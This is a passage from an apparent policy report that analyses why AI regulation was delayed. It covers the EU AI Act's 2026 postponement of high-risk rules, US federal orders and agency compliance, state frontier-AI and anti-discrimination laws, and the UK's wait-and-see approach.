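Using the later starting date cuts the lag by more than half in four of the six cases, but only drones and e-cigarettes swap places in the order. Any claim from these cases that rules take "about ten years" therefore depends on the starting date chosen, while the claim that medical software waited longer than recombinant DNA is fairly safe.

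This conclusion is less certain if the lag is measured to a different end date. The FDA's general device rules already covered the Therac-25, so a strict reader could say that medical software had no lag, while another could say that the lag has never ended because the FDA never wrote a comprehensive software rule. Congress also never passed a general statute covering privately funded recombinant DNA research.

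The National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of recombinant DNA research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident. It is hard to tell whether the guidelines prevented one or there was nothing to prevent. The NIH later exempted most experiments, and still no epidemic followed, so those experiments were probably safe from the start. There is much less evidence about the experiments that the guidelines had prohibited, because few people ran them.

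## Why did the European Union postpone its rules for high-risk AI?

The European Union's AI Act is a useful case because its lawmakers postponed part of it and gave their reasons in writing. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, then added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

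The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems, which are those used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as ranking job applicants, or in a regulated product, such as a medical device. Providers must control the quality of their data, document how the system works, allow for human oversight and make the system robust. These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products.

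In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July. The Parliament's research service dates the adoption to 29 May, which cannot be right because the Parliament had not yet held its final vote. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

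| Rules | Start under the 2024 Act | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
| High-risk AI, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
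| High-risk AI, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, but left most of the other dates unchanged. Any explanation of the postponement has to account for why the high-risk rules were delayed when most others were not.

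### Late standards and missing authorities

EU legislators explain a law in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces their reasons for the new dates. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. The legislators concluded that the added costs to companies of keeping the August 2026 date could outweigh its benefits.

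If a company follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written to support the Act, authorities presume that it complies with the law. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, the Commission asked the two European standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, one standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

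If the standards bodies had met the first deadline, companies would have had 16 months to adapt before August 2026. The Commission had requested the standards early and set a date, so the missing standards suggest a lack of capacity, though in the standards bodies rather than in the Commission.

The rules could have applied without standards. Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act for the Parliament, points out that standards are voluntary, because a company can show compliance in other ways. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), she argues that the law does need an enforcement structure in each member state, which makes the governments' delays the more important cause.

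Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess some systems before sale. A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most states behind schedule. By March 2026, the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service. Three of the eight entries on the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* were still awaiting a final national decision.

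The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, counted nine states that had named both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026 and 12 that had made some progress. Six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Trade press reports that month that nine states had finished relied on the institute's tracker, not on Commission figures. The official list is not a reliable check on this count. For instance, it had no entry for Denmark or Finland, although both had passed laws naming their authorities.

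A country without a notifying authority cannot approve assessment bodies. Hanane Taidi, who heads the trade association for those bodies, told Euronews (2025) that until the national structures exist "the system cannot fully function". This is a serious problem for makers of medical devices, who often need an outside assessment, but among the listed uses, only some biometric systems need one. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses its own product. It could therefore have complied in August 2026 even without a notifying authority in its country, though there might have been nobody to check whether it had.

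Naming an authority takes little technical knowledge. Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner, and Ireland named 15 existing bodies to do the market surveillance. Many of the governments that missed the deadline had chosen their authorities but hadn't yet passed a law to appoint them. Germany's cabinet adopted its bill in February 2026, six months after the deadline. Luxembourg's government introduced one in December 2024, and it was still a draft a year and a half later. Spain had set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, before the Act existed, but had still not settled on its notifying authority. In these countries the delay came from ordinary lawmaking, with little sign that governments found AI too hard to understand.

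### A small office that started on time

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has also been short of staff. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In the autumn of 2025 it had about 125. It had passed 140 by June 2026, when Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* reported figures that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had given to the Parliament.

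Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives several reasons why the office has struggled to hire. It advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Recruitment took months, and some candidates found other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance nationalities. The UK's AI Security Institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality, and it had about 250 staff by August 2025. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the AI Office needed at least 200 people in its compliance and safety units alone. The two units had 71 people together when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

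Yet the EU did begin enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on schedule. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* confirms that the AI Office gained its powers over these models in August 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These models had no harmonised standards either. The Commission had not requested any, and referred companies to a code of practice instead.

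The EU was willing to apply its rules for general-purpose models with too few staff and no standards, which weakens the argument that it had to postpone the high-risk rules. But general-purpose models are easier to supervise than high-risk systems. Only 27 companies had signed the code by mid-September 2025, and a single office in Brussels deals with all of them. The high-risk rules cover companies of every size, in many industries, under authorities in 27 countries.

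Fortune (2026) reports that the EU is adding 38 people to the AI Office. This matches the Commission's estimate that the Omnibus would require 53 posts, 15 of them filled from elsewhere in the Commission, leaving 38 to add. The Omnibus gives the office more to supervise, including many AI systems that run on their maker's own general-purpose model, so the new staff may do little to relieve the old shortage.

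### What else did the amendment change?

The legislators had aims besides giving the standards bodies more time. In the memorandum published with its proposal, the European Commission described the Omnibus as part of a programme to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and reduce the regulatory burden. It estimated that the amendments would save €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing.

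Caroli disputes this. She recalls that negotiators had reached some of the provisions through delicate political talks. She says the Commission could have proposed a short amendment changing only the start dates, which the Parliament and the Council might have approved within a couple of months. By including the postponement in a larger package, the Commission pressured both to accept the rest before August 2026.

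The decision to postpone also seems to have come late. On 10 November 2025, nine days before the Commission presented its proposal, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft did not delay the AI rules. The standards bodies had already missed both deadlines by then, and most governments had missed theirs, so something else may have changed the Commission's mind in the last few days. Companies were campaigning for a pause at the time. But the draft may also have left out the delay because officials were still debating it.

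The new bans are stronger evidence that the EU could act when it wanted to. The Commission had not proposed them, but legislators added them during the negotiations, citing the spread of "nudification" apps, which make realistic nude images of real people without their consent. The bans applied within five months of the regulation's date.

This ban can require a company to add safeguards as well as to stop doing something. It covers apps designed to make such images, but also general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Providers have to judge what is adequate from the state of the art, without a harmonised standard to follow. National market surveillance authorities have to enforce the bans, and in June 2026 many countries had yet to name theirs. The legislators accepted both problems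 for intimate images but not for hiring software, probably because they considered the harm more urgent and expected little opposition.

*The EU's Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore* (Scott, 2026) describes the same selectivity across EU technology policy. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen boasted in her 2026 State of the Union speech that 12 omnibus proposals were cutting administrative costs by about €17 billion a year. Minutes later, she announced a new law to protect children online.

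### A start date tied to standards

The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards or other support, such as guidance, rather than to fixed dates. Once the Commission decided that this support was ready, the rules would have applied after six months for listed uses and after twelve months for regulated products. If it had made no decision, they would have applied on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

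If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 January 2027, the rules for hiring software would have applied from 1 July 2027, five months before the final date. A decision after early June 2027 would not have made the rules apply any sooner than the final date.

Caroli criticized this arrangement, writing that if she ran a company, she would do her best to delay the standards further so that the rules applied as late as possible. Companies can do this because their engineers help write the standards. The final dates limited how much time they could gain, but in the example above, a company that delayed the standards by five months would have postponed its duties by five months.

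The Parliament and the Council kept the final dates and dropped the Commission's mechanism for an earlier start. The recital that sets the dates does not discuss that mechanism, but the Parliament presented the postponement as a way "to prevent legal uncertainty". A floating date would have left companies unsure whether they had six months to prepare or two years. With fixed dates, companies can plan, and they no longer gain time by slowing down the standards. They may still hope for another postponement, since legislators have already moved the dates once because standards were late.

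The Commission's first plan would have started the rules sooner if the standards were ready, which suggests that it took the missing standards seriously as a reason for the delay. Under the law that the Parliament and the Council adopted, the hiring rules will not apply until December 2027, even if every standard is ready in January. Only one standard had been published by October 2026, so an early start was unlikely and the legislators probably gave up little by fixing the date.

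### Did Brussels only buy time?

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the main problems with the AI Act lie in its design and that postponing the rules doesn't solve them. The same standards have to work in healthcare, law enforcement and education, so a standard that suits one field may mean little in another. Few assessment bodies are qualified to check a product under both the Act and the rules for its own industry. A company that couldn't comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new date arrives. Raposo also thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She praises the ban on intimate images because legislators identified a specific problem and fixed it.

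In the recitals, the legislators instead say that compliance became harder than expected because standards and authorities were not in place on schedule, a problem that extra time could fix. They say they wanted to make the rules easier to apply "without reducing the level of protection". They also told the Commission to have guidance and other support ready "in due time" and to issue guidelines on regulated products by 1 August 2027.

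The amendment changed more than the dates. It moved AI in machinery to the EU's machinery law and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether some AI systems in products count as high-risk. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify duties that companies already meet under other product laws, so that they don't have to meet them twice. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", which is too harsh for regulated products but fairer for listed uses. A company that sells hiring software, for example, got 16 more months and largely the same duties, with simpler paperwork if it is small or medium-sized. The recitals also don't explain what should happen if the standards are still missing in December 2027.

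*The AI Omnibus*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the Commission should have left the text of the original law alone and supported it with guidance, resources, enforcement and timely standards. AlgorithmWatch prefers that stricter law to the lighter one Raposo wants, but neither critic thinks postponing the rules would solve much.

The postponement will also have an effect beyond its 16 months. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties it would have had to meet under the original timetable. Many tools may lose this exemption fairly soon, because companies redesign software often. But the rule gives companies a reason to launch early and put off improvements,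 much as American e-cigarette makers had reason to launch products before the 2016 rule.

Virkkunen had defended the proposal by repeating that AI moves too quickly for regulators to follow. Caroli also asks how, if that is true, anyone knows that the rules will still be relevant two years later.

### How much of the delay was chosen?

The duties for listed uses start to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. The six tests for distinguishing incapacity from choice give different results for different parts of that period.

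| Part of the delay | Length for listed uses | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition and decision | Complete by April 2021 | Neither explains the postponement |
| Drafting | 3 years 3 months | Ordinary lawmaking, with new rules for general-purpose models added on the way |
| Application, as planned in 2024 | About 2 years | A choice to allow time for preparation |
| Application, as extended in 2026 | 1 year 4 months | Incapacity created the problem; legislators chose the remedy and its length |
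| Enforcement | Not yet begun | Too early to tell, with a high risk of incapacity |

The 16-month extension for listed uses is the hardest to classify as a failure or a choice. The standards bodies and many of the governments missed their deadlines while still working towards them, which suggests they were unable to meet them. The legislators changed their own deadline, but only when the standards were already more than a year behind the original schedule. The 12-month extension for regulated products looks more like a choice, because the legislators made it a year before those rules were due, when nobody could know whether the standards would be ready.

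Nine governments named both authorities, so the task was possible, and the others had probably given it a low priority. Their delay may not have been specific to AI. Agence Europe reports that the Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states that had failed to name a coordinator under the Data Governance Act, an earlier law on data sharing. Governments that are late with many kinds of EU law are unlikely to be waiting to see how AI develops.

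The Commission could have used its powers sooner. When six member states missed a February 2024 deadline for their coordinators under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission sent them formal notices about two months later, according to Agence Europe. It has the same power under the AI Act, and civil society groups urged it, in a letter published by epicenter.works, to press the late governments and not to delay the law. The Commission proposed the Omnibus three and a half months after the governments missed the AI Act's deadline. The Act also lets the Commission adopt common specifications when standards do not arrive, but the Omnibus recitals list these specifications among the things that were late. Using either power might not have saved the August 2026 date, because a formal notice only opens a procedure and common specifications require much the same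 technical work as standards.

EU bodies are mostly using the delay to prepare to apply the rules. The Commission has many guidelines to write, and the standards bodies are continuing their work. This is what one would expect if the EU postponed the rules because it was not ready to apply them. If it had mainly wanted to learn whether the rules were needed, it would have had more reason to collect evidence of harm from high-risk systems during the delay and to say what findings would lead it to change the rules.

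Once the standards and authorities were late, some postponement was hard to avoid unless the EU applied the high-risk rules without them, as it did with the rules for general-purpose models. Legislators chose to wait and decided for how long. It may become clear before December 2027 whether the national authorities can do their job, because they now have to enforce the bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

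## Why has the United States acted quickly on some AI questions and slowly on others?

The United States has presidential orders, a few federal statutes and a growing number of state laws on AI, but no counterpart to the AI Act. Some of these measures took effect within months, while others stalled for years. The technology was much the same for all of them, so the pace of technological change alone cannot explain the differences.

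### The same agencies under two sets of orders

In 2019 and 2020 President Trump signed two executive orders on AI, and Congress passed the AI in Government Act. These measures required federal agencies to work out how they might regulate AI, publish lists of the AI they used, and plan for the specialists they would need.

Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, split the three documents into 45 requirements and searched in late 2022 for public evidence that agencies had met each one. They report that they could verify fewer than 40%, but their line-by-line count puts the figure at about a quarter. Agencies had missed the deadline for another seven, and the public evidence was inconclusive for the remaining 26. Agencies may have met some of those 26 without announcing it, but much of what the orders required was that agencies publish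 information.

One of the requirements was for agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans by May 2021 setting out which statutes let them regulate AI and what rules they were considering. Eighteen months after the deadline, Lawrence and colleagues found plans from only five of the 41 agencies they thought the requirement covered. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes and four planned actions. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the safety of cars and aircraft, published no plan.

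The researchers blamed a shortage of staff, expertise and committed leaders, and also the orders themselves. Nobody had told agencies which of them had to file a plan, and a member of the responsible committee gave no answer when the researchers asked. The White House budget office also issued its instructions for the plans about 16 months late.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was far more specific. The Stanford team counted 150 requirements in it, many with a named agency and a date. Agencies had to meet 21 of them within 90 days, and the White House announced that they had met them all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) looked for evidence beyond the White House fact sheet, such as agency documents, official statements and press reports. It confirmed that 11 of the 21 were complete and eight were in progress, but could not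 find enough evidence for the other two, including a new working group at the Department of Transportation.

The rise from under 40% to 90% exaggerates the improvement, because the 90% figure includes unfinished work. The share of requirements actually completed rose from about a quarter to just over half. But agencies had roughly two to four years to carry out the earlier orders and three months to carry out Biden's order. His order may also have set the shortest deadlines for the easiest tasks.

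Another 48 deadlines fell between the 90-day and 180-day marks. In June 2024, a White House spokesperson said that the administration had met every deadline so far at "record speed", according to Axios' *White House hits latest AI EO deadlines* (2024). After a year, the White House reported more than a hundred actions, all on schedule. These are the administration's own figures, but the Stanford team independently checked one later task, a requirement that agencies publish plans for governing their own use of AI or declare that they used none. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86% of large agencies had done so by October 2024, compared with the 12% of agencies that had published regulatory plans under the 2019 order. The earlier group included some small commissions, which makes the gap look wider, but all 24 of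 the largest agencies filed within several weeks of the deadline.

### What made the agencies faster?

Stanford HAI attributes the faster action to clearer tasks, named officials, firm dates and more attention from senior people. Congress had also held hearings after Stanford HAI's first study. ChatGPT came out a few weeks after the main search for that study ended, so by 2023 agency heads could no longer treat AI as a minor subject.

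The order also made hiring easier, and the government's personnel office let agencies recruit AI specialists without the usual competition. But agencies did most of the work with the people they already had. The recruitment drive had barely started in the first 90 days, so hiring can't explain much of what happened then. Even a year later, 89% of the chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named were existing officials with another main job, and 65% of agencies had not asked Congress for money specifically for AI.

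This suggests that much of the earlier delay came from vague orders and low priority. Many agencies could have done more if somebody senior had insisted, although in 2022 their missed deadlines and lack of experts would have made them look unable to keep up. The shortage was still real, and two-thirds of the agencies that filed plans in 2024 named obstacles to using AI responsibly, most often a lack of money, expertise and equipment.

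Deadlines alone were not enough to make federal agencies act. As of 2022, agencies had met none of the four requirements in the AI in Government Act that had deadlines. One was to create a job category for AI specialists, which agencies would have needed in order to recruit them.

### Reports are quicker than rules

Biden's order mostly required advice or information. Axios quoted Brad Carson, a former Obama administration official, who described a year of work on "guidelines, memos, and reports". Agencies can write these without rulemaking, but might have needed years to turn the same work into binding rules.

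One part of the order did lead towards a binding rule. It told the Department of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. The department began collecting information under a 1950 defence production law and in September 2024 proposed a rule requiring regular reports. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked the order that day, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it.

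Some of the order's effects outlasted it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 government-wide AI requirements that were still current in July 2025. Agencies must still have a chief AI officer, for instance, and list their uses of AI every year. But most of the 94 concern the government's own use, research or purchasing of AI, and do little to bind the companies that develop it. The list doesn't show how many of the requirements agencies had met. In December 2023 the GAO made 35 nonbinding recommendations to 19 agencies on carrying out earlier AI requirements, and by July 2025 agencies had acted on only four.

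In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, proposed a binding rule that would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. For example, a trading app might learn to send prompts that make customers trade more, which earns the broker more money. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

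The SEC decided against the rule, and a later commission that wanted one would have to start with a new proposal. Incapacity doesn't explain this well, since the SEC had already drafted the rule and the main change between the two dates was in who ran the commission. Strategic deferral doesn't quite fit either, because the commission named no date or finding that would lead it to reconsider.

### The order against state laws

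Since 2025 the White House has put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into writing federal ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to achieve some of what Congress had rejected through an executive order. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes the order's instructions to several agencies. The table shows what happened to four of those instructions.

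| Task | Due in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force to sue states | 10 January | Done on 9 January |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March | Not public by late April |
| Commerce Department: say which states would lose some broadband money | 11 March | Still missing in spring |
| FTC: explain when federal law overrides state AI laws | 11 March | Proposed statement, open for comment until 31 July |

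The task force was on time but could do little at first. According to JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026), it had filed no lawsuits, partly because it was meant to wait for the Commerce Department to identify targets. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the work due in March was unfinished or at least unannounced. The same day, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit over Colorado's AI law without waiting for Commerce's list of targets, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*.

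These deadlines are useful evidence because the administration clearly wanted the work done. The order was meant to free companies from rules, so a wish to spare the industry can't explain the delay. The law was a more likely obstacle. The FTC's statute does not expressly override state laws, so the agency had to argue that a state can't require something that would make a company deceive its customers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the statement was still a proposal in July. Staffing may have mattered too. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios' *AI+ Government* that a "talent exodus" and the president's changes of mind risked creating a gap between the administration's AI policy and its implementation. Some of the same problems can therefore delay an agency whether it is writing rules or removing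 them.

The administration did better on tasks that depended less on new legal approaches. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended ways to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and spread American AI abroad. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found public evidence of progress on most of the recommendations by late August 2026. "Progress" is a looser standard than completion, but the federal government was evidently not slow on every AI issue.

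The United States chose a voluntary approach to the most capable models, often called frontier AI. An order of June 2026 invited developers to let the government examine new models before release. The final text allowed 30 days for this, down from 90 in earlier drafts. According to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, the order expressly creates no licence or approval requirement. Sean Cooksey, who had chaired the FEC when it turned down the deepfake petition and was by then working for the lobbying firm BGR, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry" in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House was worried enough about these models to ask to see them, but it decided not to make companies agree. Lack of expertise does not explain this choice of rule, because examining a model takes the same expertise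 whether or not the company has volunteered it.

### Congress could agree on images but not on frontier models

Congress has acted fairly quickly on one AI problem. In June 2024 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. The House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. Since May 2026, 23 months after the bill was introduced, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. As in the European Union, legislators moved fast on a harm that was easy to describe and that hardly anyone would defend.

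In September 2026, Cruz and Klobuchar were working together again, this time with Senate majority leader John Thune on an AI safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) describes a Congress alarmed by recent cyber incidents and worried that developers might lose control of their models. Congress already had other proposals to consider. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which a safety group thought did too little about advanced AI. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described another bill as a possible first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier models.

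None of them became law before the elections. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of a law before the elections as essentially gone.

Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, says that members of the new Congress want strong rules but that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Londono hopes this will produce a light-touch law, but it could also produce no law, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and therefore Republican votes. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks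 a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

Congress knew about the risk and had several drafts to choose from, so lack of knowledge is a weak explanation for why it passed no law. Some of those who blocked the drafts preferred to wait, and others wanted a different rule.

### Four states

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, six months after the president's order, that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning. The table covers three laws on frontier AI, from California, New York and Illinois, and Colorado's law on AI that helps make important decisions about people.

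| Law | First bill | Signed | Duties begin | Months from bill to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2025 at the earliest | July 2026 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | 24 at most |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | April 2024 | May 2024 | Never; repealed in May 2026 | None |
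| Colorado, SB 26-189, its replacement | 2026 | May 2026 | January 2027 | 33, counting from the 2024 bill |

California's 12 months do not include an earlier failed attempt. In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it in under seven months. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He asked a group of academics for advice, and their final report in June 2025 favoured openness about safety practices, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to reflect the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

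California took 23 months from the first bill to a law, and Governor Newsom chose about half of that delay. This is one of the clearer American cases of waiting to learn, because he commissioned advice during the delay and the next law followed that advice. He may also have had political reasons, since AI companies had campaigned against SB 1047.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires those reports within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost $1 million. The version that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an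 unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Illinois went further. NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers there must disclose risks and undergo independent audits. The disclosure duties begin about six months after the signing, but the yearly audits start only in 2028. The longer wait is probably sensible, because auditors need standards to audit against and few people outside the developers can do the work.

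### Why did Colorado take so long?

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters, including software for ranking job applicants. It would have required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those organisations would also have had to assess each system's effects. The legislature passed the bill about a month after it was introduced and gave both groups until February 2026 to prepare.

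Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. A task force found agreement on small changes but not on the main ones, such as how to define the decisions the law covers. A bill to revise the act died in May 2025, when Polis, the attorney general and other elected officials were asking for a delay until January 2027. At a special session in August 2025, legislators, companies and consumer groups again failed to agree on revisions, so the legislature only delayed the act's effective date, to 30 June 2026.

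Before that date, the company xAI sued, and the federal government joined the lawsuit. Executive Order 14365 had already named Colorado's act as one that might force AI models to give false results. On 14 May 2026 the state repealed the act and replaced it with one that applies from January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. Even the new date may slip in practice. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorney general scheduled a 26 October hearing on detailed rules and that enforcement remained suspended because of the lawsuit.

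Several causes delayed the act in turn. In 2025 the legislature moved the effective date because it was deadlocked over the text. The governor had already wanted a delay, so his part was deferral. By 2026 the state faced a lawsuit it might lose. There is less sign of incapacity, because the act never applied and the attorney general's office had nothing to enforce.

### Faster rules for the faster technology

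Frontier models change much more quickly than software for ranking job applicants, yet in both Europe and America the rules for hiring software have been the late ones. The speed of technological change alone therefore doesn't explain the delays. The EU applied its rules for general-purpose models on time but postponed its rules for hiring software. California's frontier law took effect within a year, while Colorado's law on decisions such as hiring will have taken almost three years if it applies in January.

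Legislators could pass the frontier laws quickly partly because the laws leave the hard questions to the companies. Under SB 53, a developer decides which tests to run and what results would be too dangerous, and has to publish its answers and keep to them. Legislators did not need to know what a safe model looks like, and the law doesn't go out of date when the tests improve. Several large developers had already published safety frameworks of this kind voluntarily. The laws also cover few companies, all of them rich. Colorado's act would have covered thousands of employers, banks, landlords and hospitals, and required them to prevent discrimination, which people define in different ways. For example, an employer could select the same proportion of male and female applicants or apply the same cut-off score to everyone, but it can't always do both.

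The states' speed therefore weakens one excuse for Congress, but it doesn't show that Congress could have regulated frontier AI properly in a year. Congress could have written a federal disclosure law, since California wrote one with far less money and fewer staff. But none of the three state laws sets a level of risk that a model must not exceed. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act came closer to that. Each legislature passed its bill in months, and the governor then removed or rejected the strictest part. Legislators were able to write such duties, but it is unclear whether they wrote them well, because nobody has had to comply with them.

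Party control also made deadlock less likely in these states than in Congress, though Colorado still deadlocked. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all four, whereas a bill in the US Senate normally needs 60 of 100 votes. The four are not a fair sample, because only laws that pass have a start date to measure. Most state AI bills never pass the legislature. Virginia's legislature passed a bill much like Colorado's in early 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

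Disclosure laws also require little from the regulator at first. A state official can check whether a company has published a framework without being able to judge it. Checking whether the company followed the framework, or whether an incident report left something out, takes technical staff, whom state governments rarely have. If the frontier laws run into the same trouble as the EU's high-risk rules, they will probably do so at that stage, after people have already counted them as on time.

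## Which other governments chose to wait, and what did they do in the meantime?

The European Union postponed rules it had already passed. The United Kingdom has put off a law on frontier AI, and China has put off a general AI law. South Korea has an AI law but is not yet fining companies under it, and Japan passed one without penalties.

A government that is waiting in order to learn should be collecting evidence. It should also have set a date or condition for revisiting its decision, and kept to it.

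### The United Kingdom

In March 2023 the UK's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The government decided not to legislate at once because it thought hasty rules could burden companies and hold back innovation. It planned to monitor how regulators got on, but set no deadline for learning from the results. It expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles later, unless the monitoring showed that they didn't need one. In February 2024 the government gave regulators £10 million to build up their expertise. It also accepted that the most capable models would eventually need binding rules, once it understood the risks better.

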